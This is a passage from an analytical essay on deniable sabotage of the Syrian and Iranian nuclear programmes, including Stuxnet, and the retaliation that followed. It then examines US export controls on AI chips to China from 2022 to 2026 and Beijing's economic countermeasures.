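Yadlin lists silence as only one cause of the mild reaction, along with North Korea's role, Syria's concealment and Israel's private briefings to its allies. Syria's denial may have mattered as much as any of these. A government that says it has lost nothing important can hardly ask others to punish the attacker, and other governments can then avoid taking a position. BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) also attributes the limited diplomatic consequences to "global silence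 and Syrian denial".

Chachko suggests that Assad's violence against civilians may also have made other states unwilling to defend Syria's sovereignty. This may help explain why Israel's admission in 2018 caused so little protest, but it cannot explain the reaction in 2007, four years before the civil war began.

Silence also had a legal disadvantage for Israel. States create customary international law by acting in the belief that the law permits what they do, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Israel has never given a legal justification for the 2007 raid, so, as Chachko points out, it is hard to cite the raid as support for a right to attack nuclear programmes early. Some lawyers had taken the silence to mean that Israel doubted its own case, but interviews Israeli leaders gave in 2018 show that they stayed silent mainly because they were worried about war.

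Syria did not rebuild the reactor. Yadlin counts this as a success for the raid, but says the civil war also diverted the attention and money that rebuilding would have needed. Islamic State later held the site for a time, and he argues it might have obtained nuclear material if the reactor had still been standing.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet's designers tried to hide the attack itself, whereas Syria knew at once that it had been bombed. The software spread through computers in many countries but damaged only industrial equipment set up like that at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges there enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Stuxnet ran them at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the breakdowns seemed to come from faulty parts or bad workmanship.

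Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. Two years later, the journalist David Sanger reported in The New York Times that the United States and Israel had developed it together under President Bush, and that President Obama had stepped up the attacks. Neither government has officially admitted this. According to Sanger, American officials hoped the operation would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran.

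Healey and Jervis (2020) call this use of cyber operations "pressure release". In peacetime, such operations let rivals hurt each other without using open force. Healey and Jervis also warn that the effect can reverse in a crisis, when an attack on a state's computers may look like the start of a war.

Estimates of the damage from Stuxnet depend on indirect evidence. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security noticed in IAEA reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. It concluded that Stuxnet might have broken them. But Iran's centrifuges were an old and unreliable design, and many failed every year for other reasons, so Stuxnet could have broken fewer than 1,000.

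The delay is harder to estimate. Obama administration officials told Sanger that the sabotage had cost Iran 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka disagreed in a 2013 article, pointing out that Iran's production of enriched uranium grew. She thought that Stuxnet might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed. The growth does not rule out a delay, because production might have grown faster without the attack. But it makes a two-year delay difficult to believe, since Iran kept most of its centrifuges running and replaced the broken ones within months.

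Iranian officials at first played the matter down. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemies had used software to cause problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, and the following April the head of Iran's civil defence organisation blamed the United States and Israel. Iran did not respond with military force. For at least the first year it could not have responded at all, because it did not know it was under attack.

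Iran then built up its own cyber forces. In August 2012 software called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and left an image of a burning American flag. Starting that September, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic so that customers could not use them. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks and said they worked for companies serving Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran denied responsibility for both campaigns.

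The best evidence of a motive is a 2013 US National Security Agency document leaked by Edward Snowden. It said intelligence indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. Analysts wrote it for other officials, so they had little reason to exaggerate for the public. But the document did not single out Stuxnet, and in 2012 the United States and Europe were also cutting Iran off from oil markets and international banking.

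The link to Aramco is weaker. In April 2012 somebody wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry, and the same document suggested that Iran had learned from that attack. Shamoon resembled it much more closely than it resembled Stuxnet, so if Iran was retaliating at Aramco, it may have been for the oil ministry attack. The attackers in both campaigns avoided physical destruction, but they chose private banks and another country's oil company, none of which had any part in enrichment or in Stuxnet. The response was therefore less violent than bombing but still an escalation, because it reached new kinds of target.

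### Killings, explosions and 60 percent enrichment

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists, most of whom had ties to the nuclear programme. They wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, who soon afterwards became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The US government denied any part in the last of these killings and condemned it, while Israel refused to comment.

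In February 2012 a motorcyclist in New Delhi stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli diplomatic car and wounded a diplomat's wife. Assassins in Tehran had used the same method. Israel accused Iran, and Iran denied it. If Israel was right, the two governments were copying each other's methods and using the same kind of denial, which let them fight without having to declare war.

The killings stopped for several years around the negotiations for the 2015 nuclear agreement. In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel had named as the head of Iran's past weapons work, was shot dead. Within a week Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and threatened to restrict inspections. Lawmakers had been working on the bill before he died, so the killing probably sped up a change that many of them already wanted.

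Saboteurs also returned to Natanz. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, and Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a mountain. On 11 April 2021 a second explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment halls and damaged centrifuges. American and Israeli intelligence officials estimated that restoring production would take at least nine months.

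Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and close to weapons grade. It began that week, using a few centrifuges in another part of the site. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as a response to the sabotage.

Iran had another reason to raise its enrichment level. Its diplomats were in Vienna discussing a return to the 2015 agreement, and a more advanced programme gave them more to bargain with. Even so, the sabotage affected the timing and gave Iranian leaders a public justification. It also led to outsiders knowing less about the programme. After another attack, on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran refused for months to let the IAEA replace its cameras there, saying that it was investigating whether the attackers had used them. Iraq had raised a similar fear about UN inspectors in the 1990s,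 with good reason, because American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on it.

A decade earlier, Braut-Hegghammer had warned in a brief for the Belfer Center that an attack might speed Iran towards a bomb that its leaders did not seem to have agreed to build. Iran did not build a bomb after the sabotage of 2021, but it moved closer to having the material for one. Deniability may have helped keep the responses short of open war, but it gave Iran no reason to slow down. The attackers could hardly offer terms for ending a campaign they would not admit to.

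### Was Stuxnet an armed attack?

The *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, examines how existing international law applies to cyber operations. About 20 legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. It does not bind any state, but governments and lawyers often consult it.

The experts compared the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons. They agreed that an operation that injures people or physically damages objects is a use of force. Stuxnet had broken machinery, so they counted it as a use of force. It was therefore illegal under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter unless an exception such as self-defence applied.

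The experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was also an "armed attack", the condition for self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice has reserved this term for the gravest uses of force. Some thought the damage at Natanz was serious enough, unless the attackers could themselves plead self-defence against a future Iranian weapon. Others did not think the damage was that serious.

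If Stuxnet was an armed attack, Iran could lawfully have used necessary and proportionate force to stop it, but if it was only a use of force, most lawyers would limit Iran to peaceful countermeasures. The US government has long rejected this distinction and holds that any illegal use of force may justify self-defence. On that view, Iran would have had a stronger case for striking back at the United States.

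In practice, secrecy weakened any claim of self-defense. Iran would have had to prove who was responsible, and by the time it knew about Stuxnet, the damage was done. Force used then would have looked like revenge, which the UN Charter does not permit.

### Experiments on retaliation

Real cases are few, and governments choose secrecy when they expect it to work, so researchers have turned to survey experiments. Participants read different versions of an imaginary attack and say how their country should respond.

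Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote a 2019 article on cyber "firebreaks" (barriers that keep a conflict from spreading to other weapons), described one of these experiments for Good Authority. They asked almost 1,100 Americans about attacks on critical infrastructure, varying both the weapon and the harm. When a cyberattack killed thousands of people, 42 percent supported air strikes in return. For the same death toll, support rose to 55 percent when the attackers had used conventional weapons and 62 percent when they had used nuclear ones. The weapon therefore affected support for retaliation, though a large minority still favored air strikes after a cyberattack.

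Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans generally prefer to answer a cyberattack in kind, but support going further as economic damage and deaths increase. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021), a study of Americans, Britons and Israelis, found that only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation. Stuxnet killed nobody, so these results would predict a mild public reaction to it.

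Uncertainty about the attacker separately affects support for retaliation. In a 2023 experiment, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin varied how sure the government claimed to be about who was responsible, and support changed greatly with its stated confidence. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), a study of 2,025 Americans, also found less support when attribution was less certain, though the effect depended on which country was suspected.

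Neither study dealt with a case like al-Kibar, where informed observers quickly worked out who was responsible. *Denying the Obvious* (2024) comes closer. It told Americans that a foreign navy had sunk two US oil tankers, and that the attacker's government had either admitted or denied it. Every version included evidence against the attacker.

| Attacker and evidence | Respondents | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
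|---|---|---|
| Iran, identified by independent observers | 954 | Nearly 14 points lower on a 100-point scale |
| Qatar, identified by independent observers | 477 | About 50 percent larger than for Iran |
| Iran, with satellite images, witnesses and other evidence | 492 | Less than a quarter as large, and not significant by the usual test |

In the first version, the denial reduced support for an air strike by 22 percent and for war by 19 percent. About a third of the effect came from doubt about who was responsible, and about a fifth from reduced concern for America's reputation. Respondents also felt less insulted. An earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between a Russian denial and an admission. A denial thus seems to help when some doubt is possible, but to lose most of its value when the evidence is overwhelming.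 The experiments tested outright denials. The researchers expected silence, which Israel chose, to have a smaller effect.

For *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) questioned 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia that killed four American soldiers and eight civilians. Depending on the version, it was an armed attack or a cyberattack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor.

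The study counted 40.7 percent of cadets as escalating after a cyberattack and only 5 percent after an armed one. Much of this gap, which seems to contradict the other experiments, comes from defining escalation as choosing a response more severe than the original attack. All the cadets had the same list of responses, and the most severe was an armed attack on a state. Those who had read about an armed attack by the Iranian army had nothing worse to choose, so they could not escalate.

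Sukin and Hedgecock compared the results with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, respondents escalated 54 percent of the time, compared with the 43 percent that random answers would have produced. After an armed attack by the same group, they escalated 9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 29 percent. The list of options therefore exaggerates the pattern but doesn't fully explain it.

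The choice of target is easier to interpret. When the Iranian army had attacked, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7 percent did, and most preferred to hit the insurgents, although 71 percent of the cadets in that group thought the ties to Iran were strong. Deniability protected Iran even from people who were fairly sure it was involved.

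### From survey respondents to leaders

Leaders differ from most survey respondents in ways that could make deniability less useful. They have secret intelligence, so a denial will leave them with less doubt, and doubt was the main reason denials worked in the tanker experiments. They may also care more about their country's reputation, but this could make deniability either less or more useful. A denial might ease a leader's fear of looking weak, as Israel hoped it would for Assad.

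Respondents also make a single choice and bear none of the consequences. In The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 52 percent of 800 online respondents chose to de-escalate after a cyber intrusion, and only 18 percent wanted to escalate with cyber operations of their own. Iran's leaders faced more than a decade of sabotage and killings, and a government that tolerates one attack may still respond after several more.

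Most of these studies asked Americans how to respond to a weaker state, so their results may also not apply to Syria and Iran. Those governments were the weaker side, had more to fear from a war, and did not have to answer to voters as an American president does. Even an accurate poll may not predict what elected leaders will do, because they often misjudge what the public wants.

War games are somewhat closer to real decisions. Kreps and Schneider note that in crisis games, American decision makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to respond with military force. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a game with 580 players in which some sides could hack an enemy's nuclear controls. Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but those who trusted their ability to disable the enemy's systems planned more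 aggressive campaigns. Secret access to a rival's systems may therefore tempt the side that has it to attack, even if the victim would have shown restraint.

Researchers also decide in advance which responses people can choose. The cadets could attack, impose sanctions, denounce the attacker or do nothing, and the respondents in the tanker experiments had a similar list. Neither group could choose to expand the programme that the saboteurs were trying to stop, as Iran did in April 2021.

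## US chip controls on China since 2022

In its main effort to keep a capability from China, the United States has since October 2022 limited the country's access to the chips that developers use to build and run advanced AI, and to the machines that make those chips. Saboteurs rarely tell their target what would make them stop, but the United States has been more open, publishing nearly every step as a regulation. American officials have usually described the controls as a narrow security measure, while Chinese officials call them an attempt to hold back their country's development. The published rules support parts of both accounts.

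### Why the United States controls chips

Developers of advanced AI need algorithms, data, skilled people and compute. Algorithms and data can cross a border in seconds, and skilled people can change employers. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that customs officers can count and stop, and developers need many thousands of them to train a leading model.

Very few companies can produce the best AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC needs machines that print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type. Because almost every stage uses some American software or equipment, the United States claims authority over foreign products. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence to ship a chip to China.

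The controls affect civilian companies as well as the military. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, attributes this to China's policy of "military-civil fusion". The policy aims to make the best commercial AI available to China's armed forces, so American controls cannot effectively target the military alone.

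France could offer Iraq a reactor that was poorly suited to making plutonium, but nobody has found an equivalent for AI, because the same chip can train a chatbot or help design a weapon. The nearest substitute is a slower chip, and much of the history of these controls is about how slow a chip must be before the United States will allow its sale to China.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips, parts for supercomputers and equipment for advanced chip factories. It also stopped Americans from working for those factories without a licence.

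A chip needed a licence only if it could do a certain amount of computing and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon produced versions for China, the A800 and H800, that computed quickly but exchanged data more slowly. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the Bureau had put too much weight on the speed of data exchange and underestimated how much developers could do by combining many weaker chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention, on 2,048 H800s.

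The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule that October, dropping the test of communication speed and relying mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. An H200, for example, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The revised rule required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and set lower thresholds for chips that packed their computing power into a small area.

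| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Access for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | By licence, with approval possible since January 2026 |

From November 2023, the licence requirement also covered Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Exporters evidently remained unsure about this, since the Bureau of Industry and Security restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

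In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that the US government also added 140 companies, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to a list of firms that Americans need a licence to supply.

The most ambitious rule came in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and China and other states under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 top chips over several years, although companies that met American security conditions could exceed it. The rule also required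 licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay below the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales. In July the administration decided to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to allow sales was part of a trade agreement in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He also said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

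Those comments undermined the case that the policy was about security. Taking a share of the revenue in August did not reduce any danger the chip had posed in April. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing score. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The H200 computes about as fast as the H800, which the United States had banned two years earlier, and has more memory. By 2026, the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

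The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms for selling H200 chips to China in January. Officials would now judge each application separately instead of refusing almost all of them. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it had sold for use in the United States, and could not delay any American order to do so. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The US government also collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States from Taiwan.

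The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticised the policy for giving China high-end chips it would not otherwise have had and making enforcement harder. But China did not take most of them. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, says Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then withheld approval for large imports. Several internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong.

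Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, but the stockpile of chips in Hong Kong suggests that Beijing's refusals mattered more than any American restriction.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The day before Kress spoke, the United States restricted another way for Chinese companies to use the same kind of chip, which was to rent computing power from data centres abroad. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, so the chip controls did not stop foreign data centres from serving Chinese customers.

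News reports have used two names for the new rule. One comes from the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and the other from the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Under a recent executive order, American officials write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", so the rule covers ordinary AI chips. Xinhua, China's state news agency, repeated the press release's wording, which could easily mislead a reader in Beijing into thinking that the United States was trying to keep superintelligence for itself.

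The rule took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other states under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the Bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

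Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by another law firm, puts the threshold for a large amount at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million, so a Chinese company renting a cluster of that size would need a licensed data centre. Splitting the work among several sites would not avoid this requirement, since the Bureau adds together data centres that operate as one.

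Some provisions support the claim that the rule is narrow. The Bureau promised to consider applications case by case, and it exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because it considered them less of a threat. The dangers it listed were weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

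But the official text also says the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced AI models with American chips, and it makes no exception for purely civilian models. Morrison Foerster, which advises businesses and has no obvious reason to take Beijing's side, describes the controls since 2022 as limiting China's access to compute for "military and civilian purposes".

The Bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before. Chinese analysts therefore had good evidence that the policy came from the centre of government, whereas targets of denial often imagine more coordination than there is.

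### A small yard or a large lead

The Biden administration's slogan for its controls was "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies and open trade in everything else. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called them tailored measures and denied that they were a "technology blockade". Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the same month that the United States was not trying to stifle China's modernisation.

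Sullivan had described a different goal in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States used to be satisfied with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips.

Later documents are more direct about the goal of keeping the US ahead. The introduction to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The H200 rule of January 2026 cites the need to maintain American technological superiority. It justifies the conditions on sales partly as a way to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

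American specialists also understood the controls as a way to slow China down. In comments on the 2023 revision collected by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), Emily Kilcrease said the rules were intended to slow China's growth in chips, supercomputing and AI. A CSIS paper on the 2022 rule described a policy to "strangle" the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries.

A state might want a large lead for safety or for dominance, and Beijing cannot tell from the controls alone which motive the United States has. American willingness to sell the H20 and H200 chips is some evidence against a plan to cripple China's economy. But Lutnick gave Beijing reason to suspect even that concession by presenting the sales as a way to keep China dependent.

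The controls have also expanded. They first covered the fastest chips and the equipment to make them, and by the end of 2026 they included memory, the foreign branches of Chinese companies, and computing power rented in third countries. Officials had mostly acted to close gaps that would have made the controls much less effective. In December 2023, for instance, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get around the limits, she would control the new one the next day. For a Chinese planner, the result is a series of restrictions with no visible end, which is dangerous according to Copeland's theory of trade.

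### How Beijing reads the controls

When the first rule came out, China's foreign ministry said the United States was abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony". In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to judge national security issues.

In March 2023, Xi told business representatives that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He was speaking about Western policy as a whole. That November he addressed technology specifically, telling Biden that stifling China's technological progress would deprive the Chinese people of their right to development.

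China's response to the November 2026 rule used more legal and economic language. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between China and other countries. He called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for American claims of authority abroad.

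China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, and asked for consultation.

Both ministries treated the rule as an economic wrong that called for an economic reply. Neither called it aggression, the word Iraq used in 1981 and Japan's leaders used in 1941. This restraint may reflect China's interest in keeping trade talks alive as much as its view of American motives. Xi has spoken of encirclement, which suggests that he sees the controls as part of something more hostile.

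Chinese experts' views vary more than official statements do, though experts are censored too. In January 2022, an institute at Peking University headed by Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of the United States, published a study of US-China technological competition. The institute concluded that separating the two countries' technology sectors would hurt both and would probably hurt China more. The researchers were worried about China's weakness, which official statements seldom admit. The study soon disappeared from the institute's website.

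Wei Shaojun, a chip specialist at Tsinghua University who has advised the government, urged Asian countries in September 2025 to stop building their AI on Nvidia's chips because he considered the dependence dangerous. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, was calmer in a People's Daily interview that June. He said his company's chips were a generation behind American ones, but that engineers could compensate by linking many Huawei chips together.

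Surveys provide little evidence of how ordinary people understand the controls. In annual polls by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Chinese respondents have rated the United States among the countries they like least. These ratings reflect the whole relationship, including Taiwan and tariffs, and people who dislike a country will probably distrust its trade rules too. Official statements, expert writing and polls all show distrust, but only some experts openly discuss what China stands to lose.

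### Minerals and import bans

China's strongest reply has been to restrict US access to rare earths and gallium. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines, and produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in some chips.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | Licences for gallium and germanium exports |
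| October 2023 | Tighter chip limits | Licences for graphite, three days later |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory, 140 companies listed | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US, the next day |
| April 2025 | High tariffs, then H20 restrictions | Licences for seven rare earths |
| September to October 2025 | Listed companies' subsidiaries also restricted | Licences for more rare earths, and for foreign goods containing them |

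The timing of China's mineral export controls in October 2023 and December 2024 makes their link to the US chip rules fairly clear. The controls with the largest effect were the rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025, which China introduced in response to Trump's tariffs and before the H20 decision. Within two months, some carmakers outside China had to stop production lines because they lacked magnets, and the United States made concessions to get supplies moving.

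China's October 2025 measures copied the American method of controlling exports by companies in other countries, which China had spent three years condemning as long-arm jurisdiction. A company anywhere in the world would have needed China's permission to export some goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. China also said it would review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

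Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, and the two presidents agreed on a truce at the end of October. China suspended its new controls for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the American rule on subsidiaries until 9 November 2026. The United States issued its remote-access rule a week after that date.

Both governments escalated, with each round of measures reaching further than the last, but neither used force, and both pulled back when the harm became clear. China could retaliate in kind because it also controlled a supply bottleneck, whereas Japan in 1941 had nothing that the United States needed as badly as Japan needed oil.

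Beijing also restricted purchases of chips that the United States still allowed companies to sell to China. In May 2023, it banned products from the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure. In 2025, regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and then told large internet companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

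China's leaders refused American chips even though Chinese companies were short of compute and wanted to buy them. This policy is better evidence of what the leaders believe than their speeches are, because it shows they were willing to slow their own AI industry to reduce the power that a supplier could have over it later.

### The dispute over tracking

In May 2025, members of Congress responded to chip smuggling by introducing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

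One method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the computer. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer. The test does not require satellite positioning or access to the user's data, and cannot by itself turn a chip off.

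On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking, and a claim by American AI experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and nobody has published evidence that the H20 had either. The company also argued that such features would help hackers.

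The suspicion was convenient for Beijing, which wanted companies to buy from Huawei, but it was also reasonable. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that American intelligence officers intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and put surveillance tools in it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Stuxnet had shown that an attacker could make industrial machines fail while their operators saw nothing wrong.

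An American official could see a location check as a way to make trade easier, because the United States would have less reason to refuse a sale to a Malaysian data centre if it could confirm that the chips stayed there. A Chinese buyer has to consider what else the same hardware could do and what a future software update might add. A supplier that could disable a country's AI chips during a crisis would have a weapon already in place, even if the feature was built for another purpose.

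Iraq had a similar worry about UN inspectors. A buyer's fear is harder to dismiss if only the supplier can examine the device, so Nvidia's denial could not settle the question.

### Did the controls slow China?

The evidence suggests that the controls reduced the compute that Chinese developers had but also made China build its own chip industry sooner, and that the first effect was still the larger one in 2026.

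Chinese developers have said they felt the shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A year later the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

China can make far fewer chips than Nvidia sells. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, in 2026. Its main product, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so the plan would have yielded at most 800,000 of these chips. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, estimated that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He expected this share to fall in 2027 because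 Nvidia was improving faster. McGuire favours strict controls, but the research group Epoch AI also found a large gap. It estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 percent.

Based on published speeds, 600,000 of the H200s in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as the 800,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's plan. Beijing was therefore holding back computing power equal to roughly a year of its leading chipmaker's production.

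The gap in AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Chinese engineers have used their chips efficiently, learned from published American research, rented compute abroad and bought smuggled chips. The controls may have done China little harm so far, but they may matter more as developers need more compute, for running models as well as training them.

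Those who think the controls backfired point to the growth of China's own chip industry. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China by SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer. According to CSIS, this was well beyond the 14- to 16-nanometre level at which the American controls were supposed to stop it. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had gone from 95 percent to zero. He was lobbying to sell more chips, but Nvidia did lose sales, and Chinese chipmakers took over many of its customers.

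Huawei relied on foreign suppliers more than it appeared to. Many of its early AI chips contained dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary, apparently without knowing they would go to Huawei. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign memory before the December 2024 controls. Its later production depends on whether Chinese companies can supply both the dies and the memory.

China was also seeking self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip industry fund in 2014, and in its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan it set a target for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of key components and materials within ten years. Xi said in 2016 that dependence on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. Defenders of the controls conclude that China would have tried to replace American chips anyway, so selling them would only have helped it in the meantime.

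That argument is strong but incomplete, because the United States was also denying China technology before 2022. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers, and the following year China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors. India had reacted in the same way to similar refusals in the 1980s. In 2018 an American ban nearly destroyed the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, and restrictions on Huawei followed in 2019. Each American restriction gave supporters of Chinese self-sufficiency another example of the risk of relying on foreign suppliers.

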